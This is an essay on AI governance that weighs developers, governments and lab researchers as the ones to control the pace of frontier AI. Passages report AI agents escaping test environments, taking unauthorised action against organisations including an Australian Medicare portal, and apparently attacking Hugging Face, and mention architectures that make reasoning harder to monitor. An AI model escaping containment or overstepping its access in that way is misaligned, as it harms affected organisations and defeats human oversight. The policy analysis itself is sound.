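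Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) quotes Amodei calling this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company used the time mainly to protect its model from theft and to improve the model's alignment, or how reliably it does what its developers intend. Smaller research projects continued, and Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied in January, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

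Outsiders can't check most of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that the company released other models on 9 November. The post also mentions a larger sacrifice. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost much of a several-month lead.

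Anthropic has also begun experimenting with a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research to make later models more capable. The wait is meant to give human researchers time to study the new model before it helps build the next. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic itself currently decides which research qualifies.

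### The promised evaluators

Evaluators embedded in a company could solve the problem of checking, because they can see whether a training run has started. Amodei bases the idea on banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

The first arrangement was not very independent. On 18 September Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture and agreed to pay it directly, although Anthropic thought pooled or government money would be better in the long run, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The two companies already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter asking that evaluators have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

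The next difficulty was what evaluators could publish. Amodei had said they should be able to publish their key findings without editorial control, but in early October Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over publication, according to two people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied that it wanted to approve the full text of reports. Publication is a problem for both companies because the details that reveal whether a model is dangerous may also help a rival copy it.

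Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced on 15 October, was much better. Six METR employees received office space, company hardware and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, though customer data and the design of the models stayed off limits. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to them, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR says it takes no money from AI companies.

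OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November, but Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fall well short of what Altman promised. One evaluator gets four months and another six weeks. METR will look for misbehaviour in a single large training run, although it had also asked to investigate internal incidents. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Altman matched Amodei's pledge within a day, but two months later OpenAI delivered a weaker version of it, so the race to the top seems to change what developers announce faster than what they do.

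Even good access has limits. Evaluators often can't predict from tests how a system will behave in the world, as several told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). METR can tell the public if Anthropic breaks a promise, but it can't order the company to stop.

### Two games between two firms

Whether voluntary restraint can last depends partly on what each developer would do if its rivals slowed down. Suppose two firms must each choose between pausing and racing. The numbers below are invented, and they combine everything each firm's leaders care about, including money and their own survival. The first number in each cell is firm A's.

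The first game is a prisoner's dilemma, so a firm does best by racing while its rival pauses.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by pausing. A therefore does better by racing in both cases. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had paused. Promising to pause doesn't change this, because a firm that believed its rival's promise would still race.

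If a government imposes a fine of more than 1 on any firm that races, pausing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does.

In the second game, racing alone is worth only 3, and pausing together is worth 4.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now A wants to do whatever B does. If *p* is the probability that B pauses, A's expected payoff is 4*p* + (1 − *p*) from pausing and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from racing, so pausing is better when *p* is more than one half. A credible promise by one firm to pause is therefore enough to give the other a reason to pause, and once both have paused, neither gains by going back to racing.

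Mistrust can prevent a mutual pause even in the second game. Suppose each firm thinks the other is careless, so that a rival's win is worth −2 to it instead of 1. Each firm will then pause only if it is more than 80 percent sure that its rival will too. A company founded on the belief that others would build AI recklessly may find it unusually hard to take this chance.

The dispute over developers is partly about whether they would rather pause together or win the race, which depends on what their leaders think would happen to the winner. A leader who expects a hurried system to escape everyone's control, including its maker's, should prefer a shared pause. One who expects the winner to get most of the profit and manage the danger well enough should prefer to win. Altman has said that pacing is "in everyone's interest", according to Axios, which sounds like a preference for a shared pause.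 Musk's prediction that research won't slow sounds more like a preference for winning.

Much of what companies say about competition fits both games. thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic won't slow the frontier alone, but a firm that pauses alone does badly in either game. Better evidence would come from seeing what a developer does after its rivals have verifiably stopped, which nobody has seen yet. OpenAI's autumn pause is weak evidence because OpenAI was fixing its own failures and could start again at any time.

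The firms also play the first game more than once, which can make a pause last. If each firm can see what the other does and will race forever after being cheated, a firm that cheats gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round. Pausing can then last if each round has at least an even chance of being followed by another. But a developer that expects AI to start improving itself rapidly may think the next round will be the last, in which case the threat of retaliation does little to deter it from cheating.

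### Competition as compulsion

Marx would have expected the first game. In *Capital* (1867), he argued that competition forces the rules of capitalist production on each owner, whether or not he is a good person. An owner who spends more than his rivals on his workers' safety has higher costs, so his rivals can charge less and take his customers. He then has to copy them or go out of business and lose his place to someone less scrupulous, so the firms that remain behave much alike.

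For an AI developer, safety takes time as well as money, but the argument is the same. The political scientist Sarah Kreps raised a version of it to Boston 25 News, wondering whether American companies would loosen their safeguards as Chinese models with fewer restrictions improved. Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause fits the argument well, since the company tied its willingness to pause to its position in the race.

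Competition doesn't constrain every firm equally, though. Marx was thinking of mills and potteries that sold nearly identical goods at thin margins. Anthropic has large cash reserves and few close rivals, and it held back a leading model for four months without collapsing. A company in that position has some freedom from competitive pressure, at least until a rival catches up.

Marx also recorded a case that suggests a law binding every firm could be a way out. In 1863, 26 pottery firms in Staffordshire, including Josiah Wedgwood and Sons, asked the British government for a law to limit children's working hours. They deplored the existing conditions but thought no agreement among manufacturers could prevent them. Parliament extended the Factory Acts to the potteries the next year.

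Amodei wants a similar regulator, with the power to block the training of an unsafe model as well as its release. He has said that only legislation can make sure that companies generally comply, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Corporate governance is a weaker substitute because founders with enough votes can ignore impatient shareholders but still have to respond to competitors. Private agreements are also weaker, since an agreement to slow down could break competition law, which is why Amodei wants governments involved.

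The developers' best contribution may therefore be to ask for a law, supply the evidence for it and stop opposing stricter ones. But a company that asks for regulation can still try to shape the rules to suit itself. A limit that holds all firms roughly where they are benefits the leading firm most. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei may be sincere, but notes that his company was winning the race when he asked everyone to slow down.

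### What shareholders change

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion. The listing changed little about who formally controls the company, because public shareholders have no say in how it is run. But it brought in many investors who paid a high price expecting growth, and the share price now reflects their opinion of every safety decision. Employees who own shares can see that price too, and a founder who can outvote investors may still hesitate to make a decision that would halve his employees' savings.

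The founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth, which reduces what they personally gain from racing. But a founder who wants to fund good causes still has an incentive to race, since a higher share price would let them fund more.

Listing on a stock exchange can also make a company's statements more credible. Before going public, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it had delayed training a new model by more than a month. Tech Trenches doubts most other claims about the delay but accepts that the schedule changed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Securities law gives outsiders a partial check on Anthropic's claims, though it would punish the company only for misleading investors, not for endangering other people.

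The shares rose by about 7 percent on the morning of 30 November, when Amodei announced the delay. Investors evidently did not regard six weeks as a serious loss, although the rise is hard to interpret because index funds also had to buy the shares that day. An enforceable duty to stop, with no date for starting again, would be a much harsher test. OpenAI may face the same pressure if it goes ahead with its own listing.

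### Nobody chose them

Developers have considerable leverage over their own systems and some interest in preventing the worst outcomes. They would still have difficulty with authorisation even if every chief executive were sincere and every pause were real. People disagree about how much risk to accept for faster cures, and knowing how a model works doesn't settle the question. An engineer can estimate how likely a dam is to fail, but the people who live below it should have a say in whether that risk is acceptable.

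The companies largely concede this. Amodei writes that society must have a say in how AI is used, and that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says his company wants democratic processes to decide the pace of progress. But the companies still decide when to train and when to stop, and people linked to them spend heavily on the elections that are supposed to produce the democratic decision.

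Wider agreement among developers would not remove the problem, and could make it worse. If the five largest companies agreed to halve their pace of development, many people would be relieved, but five companies would have decided how long everyone waits for whatever AI can provide. They could also speed up again a week later, and nobody outside the companies would have a right to object.

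## The case for states

A state can hold developers to a slowdown even after they change their minds. It can pass a law that covers every developer in its territory, send inspectors to see whether they obey, and fine or close the ones that don't. In a democracy, voters can also remove a government that handles AI badly.

### Powers that companies lack

Developers can't fine a rival that races ahead, or exempt their own agreements from competition law. A legislature can do both.

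A state can also pay inspectors out of taxes, so that they don't depend on the companies they inspect for income. Anthropic pays Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, directly, which gives Accenture a reason to keep Anthropic happy. Britain's latest Budget put £500 million towards testing frontier AI, building AI-powered cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

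The law protects people who have never bought the product. A customer who distrusts a developer can cancel her subscription, but that doesn't protect her neighbour, whose hospital may go offline if somebody's AI agents attack it.

Elections give governments a form of consent that developers lack. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, says that elected governments should shape AI's future. Elections are an imprecise way to consent to an AI policy, since a voter who likes a party's AI policy may dislike its taxes. AI also seemed "largely peripheral" for Burnham when he took office in July 2026, according to the Financial Times, as quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* But British voters can at least punish Burnham for a bad decision about AI, which they can't do to Amodei.

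Finally, a law stays in force after public attention fades, until a legislature repeals it. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause by revising its own policy, whereas a government would usually have to win a vote in public to drop a statutory duty.

### Binding law in Europe and California

The European Union has the strongest powers so far. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. The AI Act, which grants these powers, also requires developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them, a version of the first safety demand, outside evaluation.

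In late August the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal questions. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set asked leading developers about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models already on the market. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Each request must warn of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model itself.

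On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped their test environments, asking how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the reports gave no overall picture. She had learned of some cases from the press, and sometimes the companies didn't know what their agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

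By then, nearly four months had passed since the Hugging Face breach. Bloomberg's sources said formal investigations might begin in December or January, but the Commission confirmed only that it was studying the companies' answers. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, which relays the Bloomberg report, adds that the AI Act exempts some research, which could complicate a case because the agents escaped during internal testing. The Commission might still treat the escapes as a failure to assess risks.

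A fine of three percent of a year's turnover is about eleven days' revenue, and a developer might rather pay it than lose a lead of several months. Losing the European market would hurt far more, so the power to restrict access probably matters more than the power to fine.

California's 2025 law, Senate Bill 53, also binds developers, but mostly to disclosure. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state, and the law protects employee whistleblowers. It does not let California block a release, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

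### Voluntary measures in Washington and London

The US federal government has relied on promises. In June Donald Trump ordered a voluntary system for examining frontier models before release. On 29 September he and executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (His administration now calls AI "super intelligence".) The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, to keep an internal team that checks the monitoring, and to accept outside audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

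It isn't clear what would happen to a company that skipped its audit. The accord seems to have no legal force. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* reports that the group, which Trump set up on 4 October, has no announced role in enforcing it. One member, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers. A developer that advertised its compliance while ignoring the accord might face such action, but one that openly withdrew probably would not. The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Meanwhile, Trump has ruled out the federal regulation that some of the companies have asked for.

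Britain has more expertise than the United States but hardly more law. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, has about eight times the roughly $10 million annual budget of its American counterpart, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The institute tests models before release, but only with developers' permission.

In the autumn of 2026 that permission began to look insecure. Press reports in September claimed that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. The institute wrote that month that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 model. By 12 October the institute was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. *UK given access to safety-test latest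 AI models, minister says*, in The Indian Express, reported that Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, was confident that this would continue but said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

On the same day, Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. The one bill before Parliament, on cyber security, would require hospitals, energy suppliers and data centres to protect themselves and report serious attacks within 24 hours. This may be useful, but the duties would fall mainly on the potential victims of an AI agent and not on its developer.

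Members of Parliament on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee want to go further. In November their *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any power to demand access to a model or to stop its deployment. They want a bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from the AI Security Institute. The regulator could pause dangerous training as well as block a release, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. These powers would create an enforceable duty to stop, the second of the three safety demands. On 30 November Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI and a plan for an international compact, but no such bill.

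### Officials and their independence

Like Hegel's civil servants, staff at the AI Security Institute are paid by the state and don't depend on a developer's profits. They have also told their government things it would probably rather not hear. On 29 November the institute warned Burnham in a letter that AI might outpace people's ability to control it if development continued as it was, though it stressed that this was highly uncertain. Burnham read the passage to a parliamentary committee the next day, and Byrne (2026) printed the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

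But financial independence is not enough when the people you inspect control the evidence. The institute needs the goodwill of developers and, it seems, of the White House, so its officials have a reason to avoid offending either. An evaluator who hopes to work at a frontier developer may also hesitate before publishing a damaging report on it. There is no public evidence that this has happened at the institute, and its November letter is some evidence against it.

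Hegel's officials also decided what was good for the public without asking. The parliamentary committee would instead have the institute supply technical evidence, ministers who answer to Parliament decide what risks society should accept, and the new regulator enforce the limits. An official could then report that a model had a one in a thousand chance of causing a disaster without also deciding whether the public should accept that risk.

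The AI Act's Advisory Forum, which brings outside groups together to advise the Commission, is a rough European equivalent of the Corporations that Hegel wanted as a check from below. In November its members elected two co-chairs, one from a civil liberties organisation and one from a Portuguese AI company (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Unlike Hegel's Corporations, the forum can only advise, so it can't obstruct an official who ignores it.

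### Why governments avoid frightening investors

Even honest officials may be unable to press a demand that costs investors a lot of money. The American sociologist Fred Block explained why in a 1977 essay, now online at Jacobin as *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule* (2020). Block thought the state would serve capitalists even if they had no influence over it through friendships, lobbying or a shared background. Many Marxists thought the state served capitalists because they controlled it in these ways.

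1. The people who run the state, whom Block calls state managers, do not run the economy. Private owners decide whether to build a factory or hire workers.
2. State managers need those owners to invest. Investment produces the taxes that pay for government, and voters tend to blame governments for unemployment.
3. Owners invest when they expect a profit. Their expectations depend partly on politics, and Block calls the general mood business confidence.
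4. A policy that damages business confidence reduces investment. Nobody has to organise this, because each owner is only looking after his own money.
5. State managers can see this coming, so they avoid such policies in the first place.

The political scientist Charles Lindblom reached a similar conclusion in *The Market as Prison* (1982), emphasising that the punishment is automatic. Citizens who dislike a law have to organise, march or wait for an election, but an investor can put off a project, and people lose their jobs whether or not he meant to influence anyone. Lindblom compared the market to a prison because policymakers give up many reforms before anyone has argued against them.

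Neither writer thought reform was impossible. Block allowed for exceptional circumstances, such as war and depression, when business confidence matters less. Investors who have already stopped investing have little left to threaten. The usual example is the New Deal in the United States. According to Skocpol (1980), the federal government changed during the Depression from a business-dominated regime into a "broker state" that also bargained with farmers and organised labour. But the reformers never achieved a truly social-democratic programme or full economic recovery.

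Markets also depend on states. According to the summary of his work in The New York Review of Books, Lindblom held that markets exist only under the protection of political authority. An AI developer needs courts to enforce its contracts, police to protect its data centres and government permission to connect them to the electricity grid. So investors can't do without states, although they can often choose between them.

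### How well the argument fits AI

The scale of investment makes the argument look strong. Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to chips and servers, and much of it will go to suppliers, who will hire people in response. An official who stopped Anthropic's training for a year would also threaten those suppliers, their employees, and pension savers whose funds hold Anthropic shares.

In 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm and to keep the ability to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, noting in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A year later he signed the much milder Senate Bill 53. This sequence fits Block's theory, but it doesn't prove that Newsom was worried about investment. He also reasonably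 objected that the first bill judged models by their size and cost and ignored how people would use them.

Even people who want strict rules now tend to argue for them on economic grounds. The British committee began its case for a powerful regulator with an estimate that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. On this reasoning, safety matters because businesses won't adopt a technology they don't trust. The argument is probably politically effective, but it gives MPs fewer arguments for a rule that would make people safer but shrink the economy.

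Other cases count against a simple version of the theory. The European Union passed the AI Act despite warnings from technology companies that it would drive away investment. In 2022 the US government barred Nvidia from selling its most advanced chips to Chinese customers, although Nvidia wanted the sales. And Trump has turned down regulation that some AI developers requested.

Block's theory can explain some of this. It concerns the confidence of investors in general, so a government might refuse a developer's request for regulation if it thought other investors would dislike the rules. The chip ban is harder to explain, because it shows a government putting security ahead of a large company's profits in peacetime. Europe may be a special case, since it has fewer frontier developers to lose. The theory would then predict, awkwardly, that the governments freest to regulate frontier AI are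 those with the least of it in their territory.

AI might also turn some investors into supporters of regulation. Burnham said that Britain's cyber security agency had learned of more AI-assisted cyber attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The Bank of England has also warned of risks from frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. A bank that loses a week's business because of someone else's AI agent has good reason to want stricter controls on agents. If enough businesses agreed, business confidence would depend on regulating AI, and the mechanism that Block described would push officials towards regulation instead of away from it.

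This has not yet happened on the scale needed to halt a training run. For now, the theory predicts fairly well which demands governments will accept. Disclosure and testing cost investors little, while an indefinite stop could cost them hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Harm across borders

In 2026, OpenAI agents took unauthorised action against several organisations, including the Australian government, according to Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026). One agent opened files on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

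Australia can ban OpenAI's products, but OpenAI's agents could still reach Australian websites without an Australian customer. Only the American government can inspect OpenAI's offices and order it to stop training, and it isn't accountable to Australians because they don't vote for it. Australians can withdraw their support from their own government, but that government can do little about the agents.

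This problem would remain even if every official were incorruptible and no investor had any influence. The inequality that gives a single developer a reason to release a model early also applies to countries. Suppose a country gains *G* by letting its developers continue, and its own people bear a share *s* of the worldwide damage *D*. A government that faithfully serves its citizens will then let its developers continue whenever *G* > *sD*.

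The United States has about 4 percent of the world's people. A development worth $100 billion to Americans would therefore leave them better off unless it did more than $2.5 trillion of damage worldwide, assuming the damage was spread evenly across people. The true threshold is probably lower, because Americans own a lot of the computers that an agent might attack, and many Americans care what happens to foreigners. But a government that did exactly what its voters wanted could still impose large risks on everybody else.

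### Military rivalry

Rivalry between states makes *G* larger. Trump has made winning the AI race against China a top national priority, and a government that expects AI to decide future wars will count a lead over its rival as a gain in itself. The sociologist Theda Skocpol complained that Marxists overlook such interests, and thought the state had "a logic and interests of its own" (quoted in Miliband, *State Power and Class Interests*, 1983). Block's state managers want growth, but they also want to stay ahead of other states.

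The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic shows what a state can do to a frontier developer when it believes its interests are at stake. Anthropic barred the military from using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and it refused to drop these limits. Early in 2026 the department responded by designating the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage the military. The designation threatened Anthropic's business with military contractors and with the department itself, and Anthropic challenged it in court.

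The US government has plenty of leverage, but in this case it used that leverage to remove a restriction. Its supporters can fairly reply that nobody elected Anthropic, and that a private company shouldn't decide how a country defends itself. Developers face the same objection when they claim to speak for humanity. But an elected government's right to overrule a company doesn't make its decision safer for other people, least of all for those in countries it might fight.

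The third safety demand, an international agreement to slow development, depends on two rivals, the United States and China. On 25 September, after Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. For example, if an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company during a test, the US government could explain that it wasn't an act of war. But neither government has promised to slow down, and talking about incidents doesn't let either check what the other is training.

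### Middle powers and international bodies

Middle powers such as Britain, Canada and Australia are rich and well organised but don't lead the AI race. Their supporters argue that these countries have a broader interest in safety, because they are exposed to the danger and have less to gain from running the risk.

This is partly right, because the inequality implies that a middle power can favour a slowdown out of ordinary self-interest. Britain, for example, has less than 1 percent of the world's people, so the share of the world's damage that it cares about, *s*, is smaller than that of the United States. But its gain, *G*, may be smaller by an even greater proportion, because the profits and the military lead go mostly to others.

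This interest is less secure than it looks, because middle powers also want cheap access to the best models and an AI industry of their own. The British committee hopes that testing and certifying AI will become a major export. That would give Britain a reason to support outside evaluation, but a much weaker reason to support a long halt that left evaluators with nothing new to test.

Burnham wants to use Britain's G20 presidency to agree a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027. He has proposed four "guardrails". People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

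The first three would be valuable if they bound developers, but none of the four would limit the pace of development. The summit could also come too late if Amodei is even roughly right about how soon a swarm of agents could take over the internet. Burnham has acknowledged that the world can't wait for it. He also needs agreement from Trump, who has dismissed the need for international guardrails.

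Middle powers largely lack leverage if each acts alone. Narayan described British dependence on foreign AI as a question of "democratic power", because voters can't use their government to control what it doesn't control itself. The journalist Tom Ough, quoted in The Week, suggests that Britain could gain influence by developing downloadable models and building many more data centres. This might work, but it would also give Britain more to lose from a slowdown, which could weaken the broad interest that made it a promising candidate.

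Some smaller countries already have another kind of leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government controls exports of those machines. Taiwan makes most of the chips, so the two countries together could slow frontier AI almost everywhere. But both rely on the United States for their defence, so it is hard to imagine them using this power against American developers. The Netherlands has so far restricted ASML's exports to China, under American pressure.

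The European Union is better placed, because developers want its customers and it can bar their models. Acting would still be risky, because Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could worsen relations with Washington. According to Uuk, the Commission was hoping for a global deal after the US midterm elections. A group of middle powers that threatened to close their markets together would be harder to punish than any one of them, provided that none accepted a private deal to leave.

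*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, proposes starting with the most powerful countries. The United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent AI from advancing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Each would support the agreement's checks and could also verify compliance itself. The two countries would be the first members of an executive council, kept small so that it can respond quickly. Other states with significant power or specific leverage over AI could join the council later.

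The proposal is realistic about leverage, since no agreement to slow down could work without the United States and China. But its authorisation is poor. The two countries have only about a fifth of the world's people, and the Chinese don't choose their government in competitive elections. Americans, about 4% of the world's people, would be the only ones able to vote out a member of the original council.

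A body with wider membership, such as the United Nations, would have a better claim to speak for everyone. If its members covered the whole world, they would together bear all the damage and have no outsiders to push the risk onto. But the UN's members are governments, many of them unelected, and either the United States or China could veto a binding measure in the Security Council. International inspectors could enter an American data centre only if the US government let them in, much as British evaluators can test an American model only while its developer agrees.

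## The case for AI researchers and laboratory staff

Companies and governments can decide what AI to build, but they need researchers and engineers to build it. These people are few, well informed and hard to replace. If enough of them refused to do a piece of work, it would probably stop, whatever their employer or government wanted.

### Gouldner's New Class

In *The Future of Intellectuals and the Rise of the New Class* (1979), the American sociologist Alvin Gouldner argued that educated people could serve the general interest, though he did not entirely trust them. Marx had divided capitalist society into owners and workers. Gouldner added a third class, whose members supply technical expertise (McGowan, *The future of the intellectuals*, 2016). They range from literary scholars to engineers, and they live off what Gouldner called cultural capital, the education and skills that bring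 in an income much as land does for a landlord.

Members of this New Class also share a way of arguing, which Gouldner called the culture of critical discourse. According to Fraga (2023), in *Cultura del discurso crítico*, its rules require people to justify their claims with arguments and forbid appeals to authority, and any agreement must be voluntary. If a junior engineer finds a mistake in her director's calculations, for example, he can't answer by citing his rank. People who work this way need the freedom to criticise, and everyone else benefits from that freedom. Gouldner thought their habit of criticism would undermine every privilege, including their own.

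Gouldner supported the New Class because he saw no better candidate, but he called it a "flawed universal class", since its members also look after themselves. A qualification earns more when few people hold it, so those who have one gain by making it hard to get. They also earn private income from knowledge that many generations built up. And they tend to think that the most competent people, "that is, themselves", should run the world (quoted in Quadrant, 1983).

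He expected it to displace the owners of capital, but it has not. Lazere, Ohmann and Schryer (2008), in *University and Class Warfare*, disagree about why. Schryer blames specialisation, which split educated people into disciplines with little in common. Ohmann puts more weight on the owners, who reasserted their power from about 1980. AI researchers have less to fear from specialisation, since many of them share a field, an employer and even a building, but their employers are among the richest companies in the world.

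The sociologist Karl Mannheim had earlier placed similar hopes in intellectuals who were relatively unattached to any class and whose education let them see a conflict from several sides. A researcher who owns shares in her employer has a financial stake in its success, so she is much less detached than the intellectuals Mannheim described.

Her contract may also forbid the criticism that Gouldner valued. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that DeepMind's researchers agree not to share negative opinions about the company for the rest of their lives. The company is looking to change the clause after former employee Sofia Liguori made it public.

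### Scarce skills and inside knowledge

In *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, the journalist Lovely argues that without legislation, researchers' labour is one of the main influences on what the industry does. The most sought-after researchers can command billion-dollar pay packages. A company can replace a dozen warehouse workers within a month, but it may fall behind its rivals if it loses the dozen people who know how to train its largest model. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind is so worried about losing people that it has had no layoffs in years.

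Staff also know things that outsiders don't. Andrias, who teaches law at Columbia University, argues in *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too* that engineers understand these systems better than regulators or the executives who deploy them, and can see risks sooner. An outside evaluator tests the model that a company submits, but a researcher who helped train it may know which earlier versions misbehaved, and whether the safety team asked for another month and didn't get it. Such knowledge is incomplete, though. OpenAI's staff took days to work out that their own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face.

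Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made a more original argument in November 2026. He imagines that OpenAI orders its researchers to build a looped transformer, a design that makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor. The researchers object, and Sam Altman replies that Anthropic will build one if they don't. The researchers then ask Anthropic's staff whether they would strike if Anthropic built one. If they would, Altman no longer has to worry about Anthropic building it first.

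Competition law could stop the two companies from making this agreement themselves, but in America it gives workers more room to act together. Alexander admits that Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could still build the looped transformer, but he hopes an agreement between two workforces would give the rest of the industry, or a government, something to copy.

He also thinks an organised workforce could help executives who already want to be careful. A chief executive who promises to admit outside evaluators by March has trouble proving he means it. The promise is easier to believe when his staff have said they will protest publicly if he misses the date.

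### How a joint refusal would work

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each of two firms gains 1 by racing, whatever its rival does. If the staff of each firm promise to strike if their own employer races, and a strike would reduce the employer's payoff by more than 1, each firm does better by pausing. The threat works like a government fine, and the firms don't have to trust each other.

The staff's promise to strike has to be credible. If one firm races while the other pauses, it may win the market, and its employees' shares will then be worth more. The agreement would require those employees to strike just when a strike would cost them the most, and they might well find reasons to wait.

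The size of *c* depends on what the strikers stop doing. DeepMind employees have discussed "research strikes", in which they would stop work likely to significantly improve products such as the AI assistant Gemini, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. A hospital that already uses Gemini could keep using it, and Google would lose little money at first. But AI models become outdated so quickly that a six-month research strike could be ruinous.

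Refusing to do one particular job takes fewer people than a full strike. If only 15 researchers at a company know how to build a looped transformer, those 15 can delay the work, at least until somebody else learns how. But the refusal also costs the company less, so it gives staff less power to win anything beyond stopping that job.

A strike over safety could increase the danger if only the safety staff walk out, and they are the employees most likely to join. The company could then keep making its models more powerful without the people who test them. Organisers therefore also have to persuade colleagues who joined the company for the research or the money.

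### What the law protects

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act, the main American law on unions, protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a recognised union. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court held that an employer could not lawfully fire seven non-union machinists for walking out of a bitterly cold workshop.

Whether the law protects researchers who act together depends partly on their reason for acting. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court held that employees may campaign together on wider issues that affect them as employees, such as minimum-wage laws, but that some issues are too remote. A demand for more safety staff or whistleblower protection is probably close enough to working conditions, but a demand for an international slowdown probably isn't. Arguing that human extinction would damage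 working conditions doesn't help, because, as Alexander explains, it would damage everything else just as much.

Laboratory staff can strike over an issue remote from their working conditions, but their employer may then fire them. Alexander thinks this hardly matters, because good researchers are worth tens of millions of dollars each and no company wants to fire dozens of them. He may be right about a large group of top researchers, but a junior engineer who joins them takes a bigger risk.

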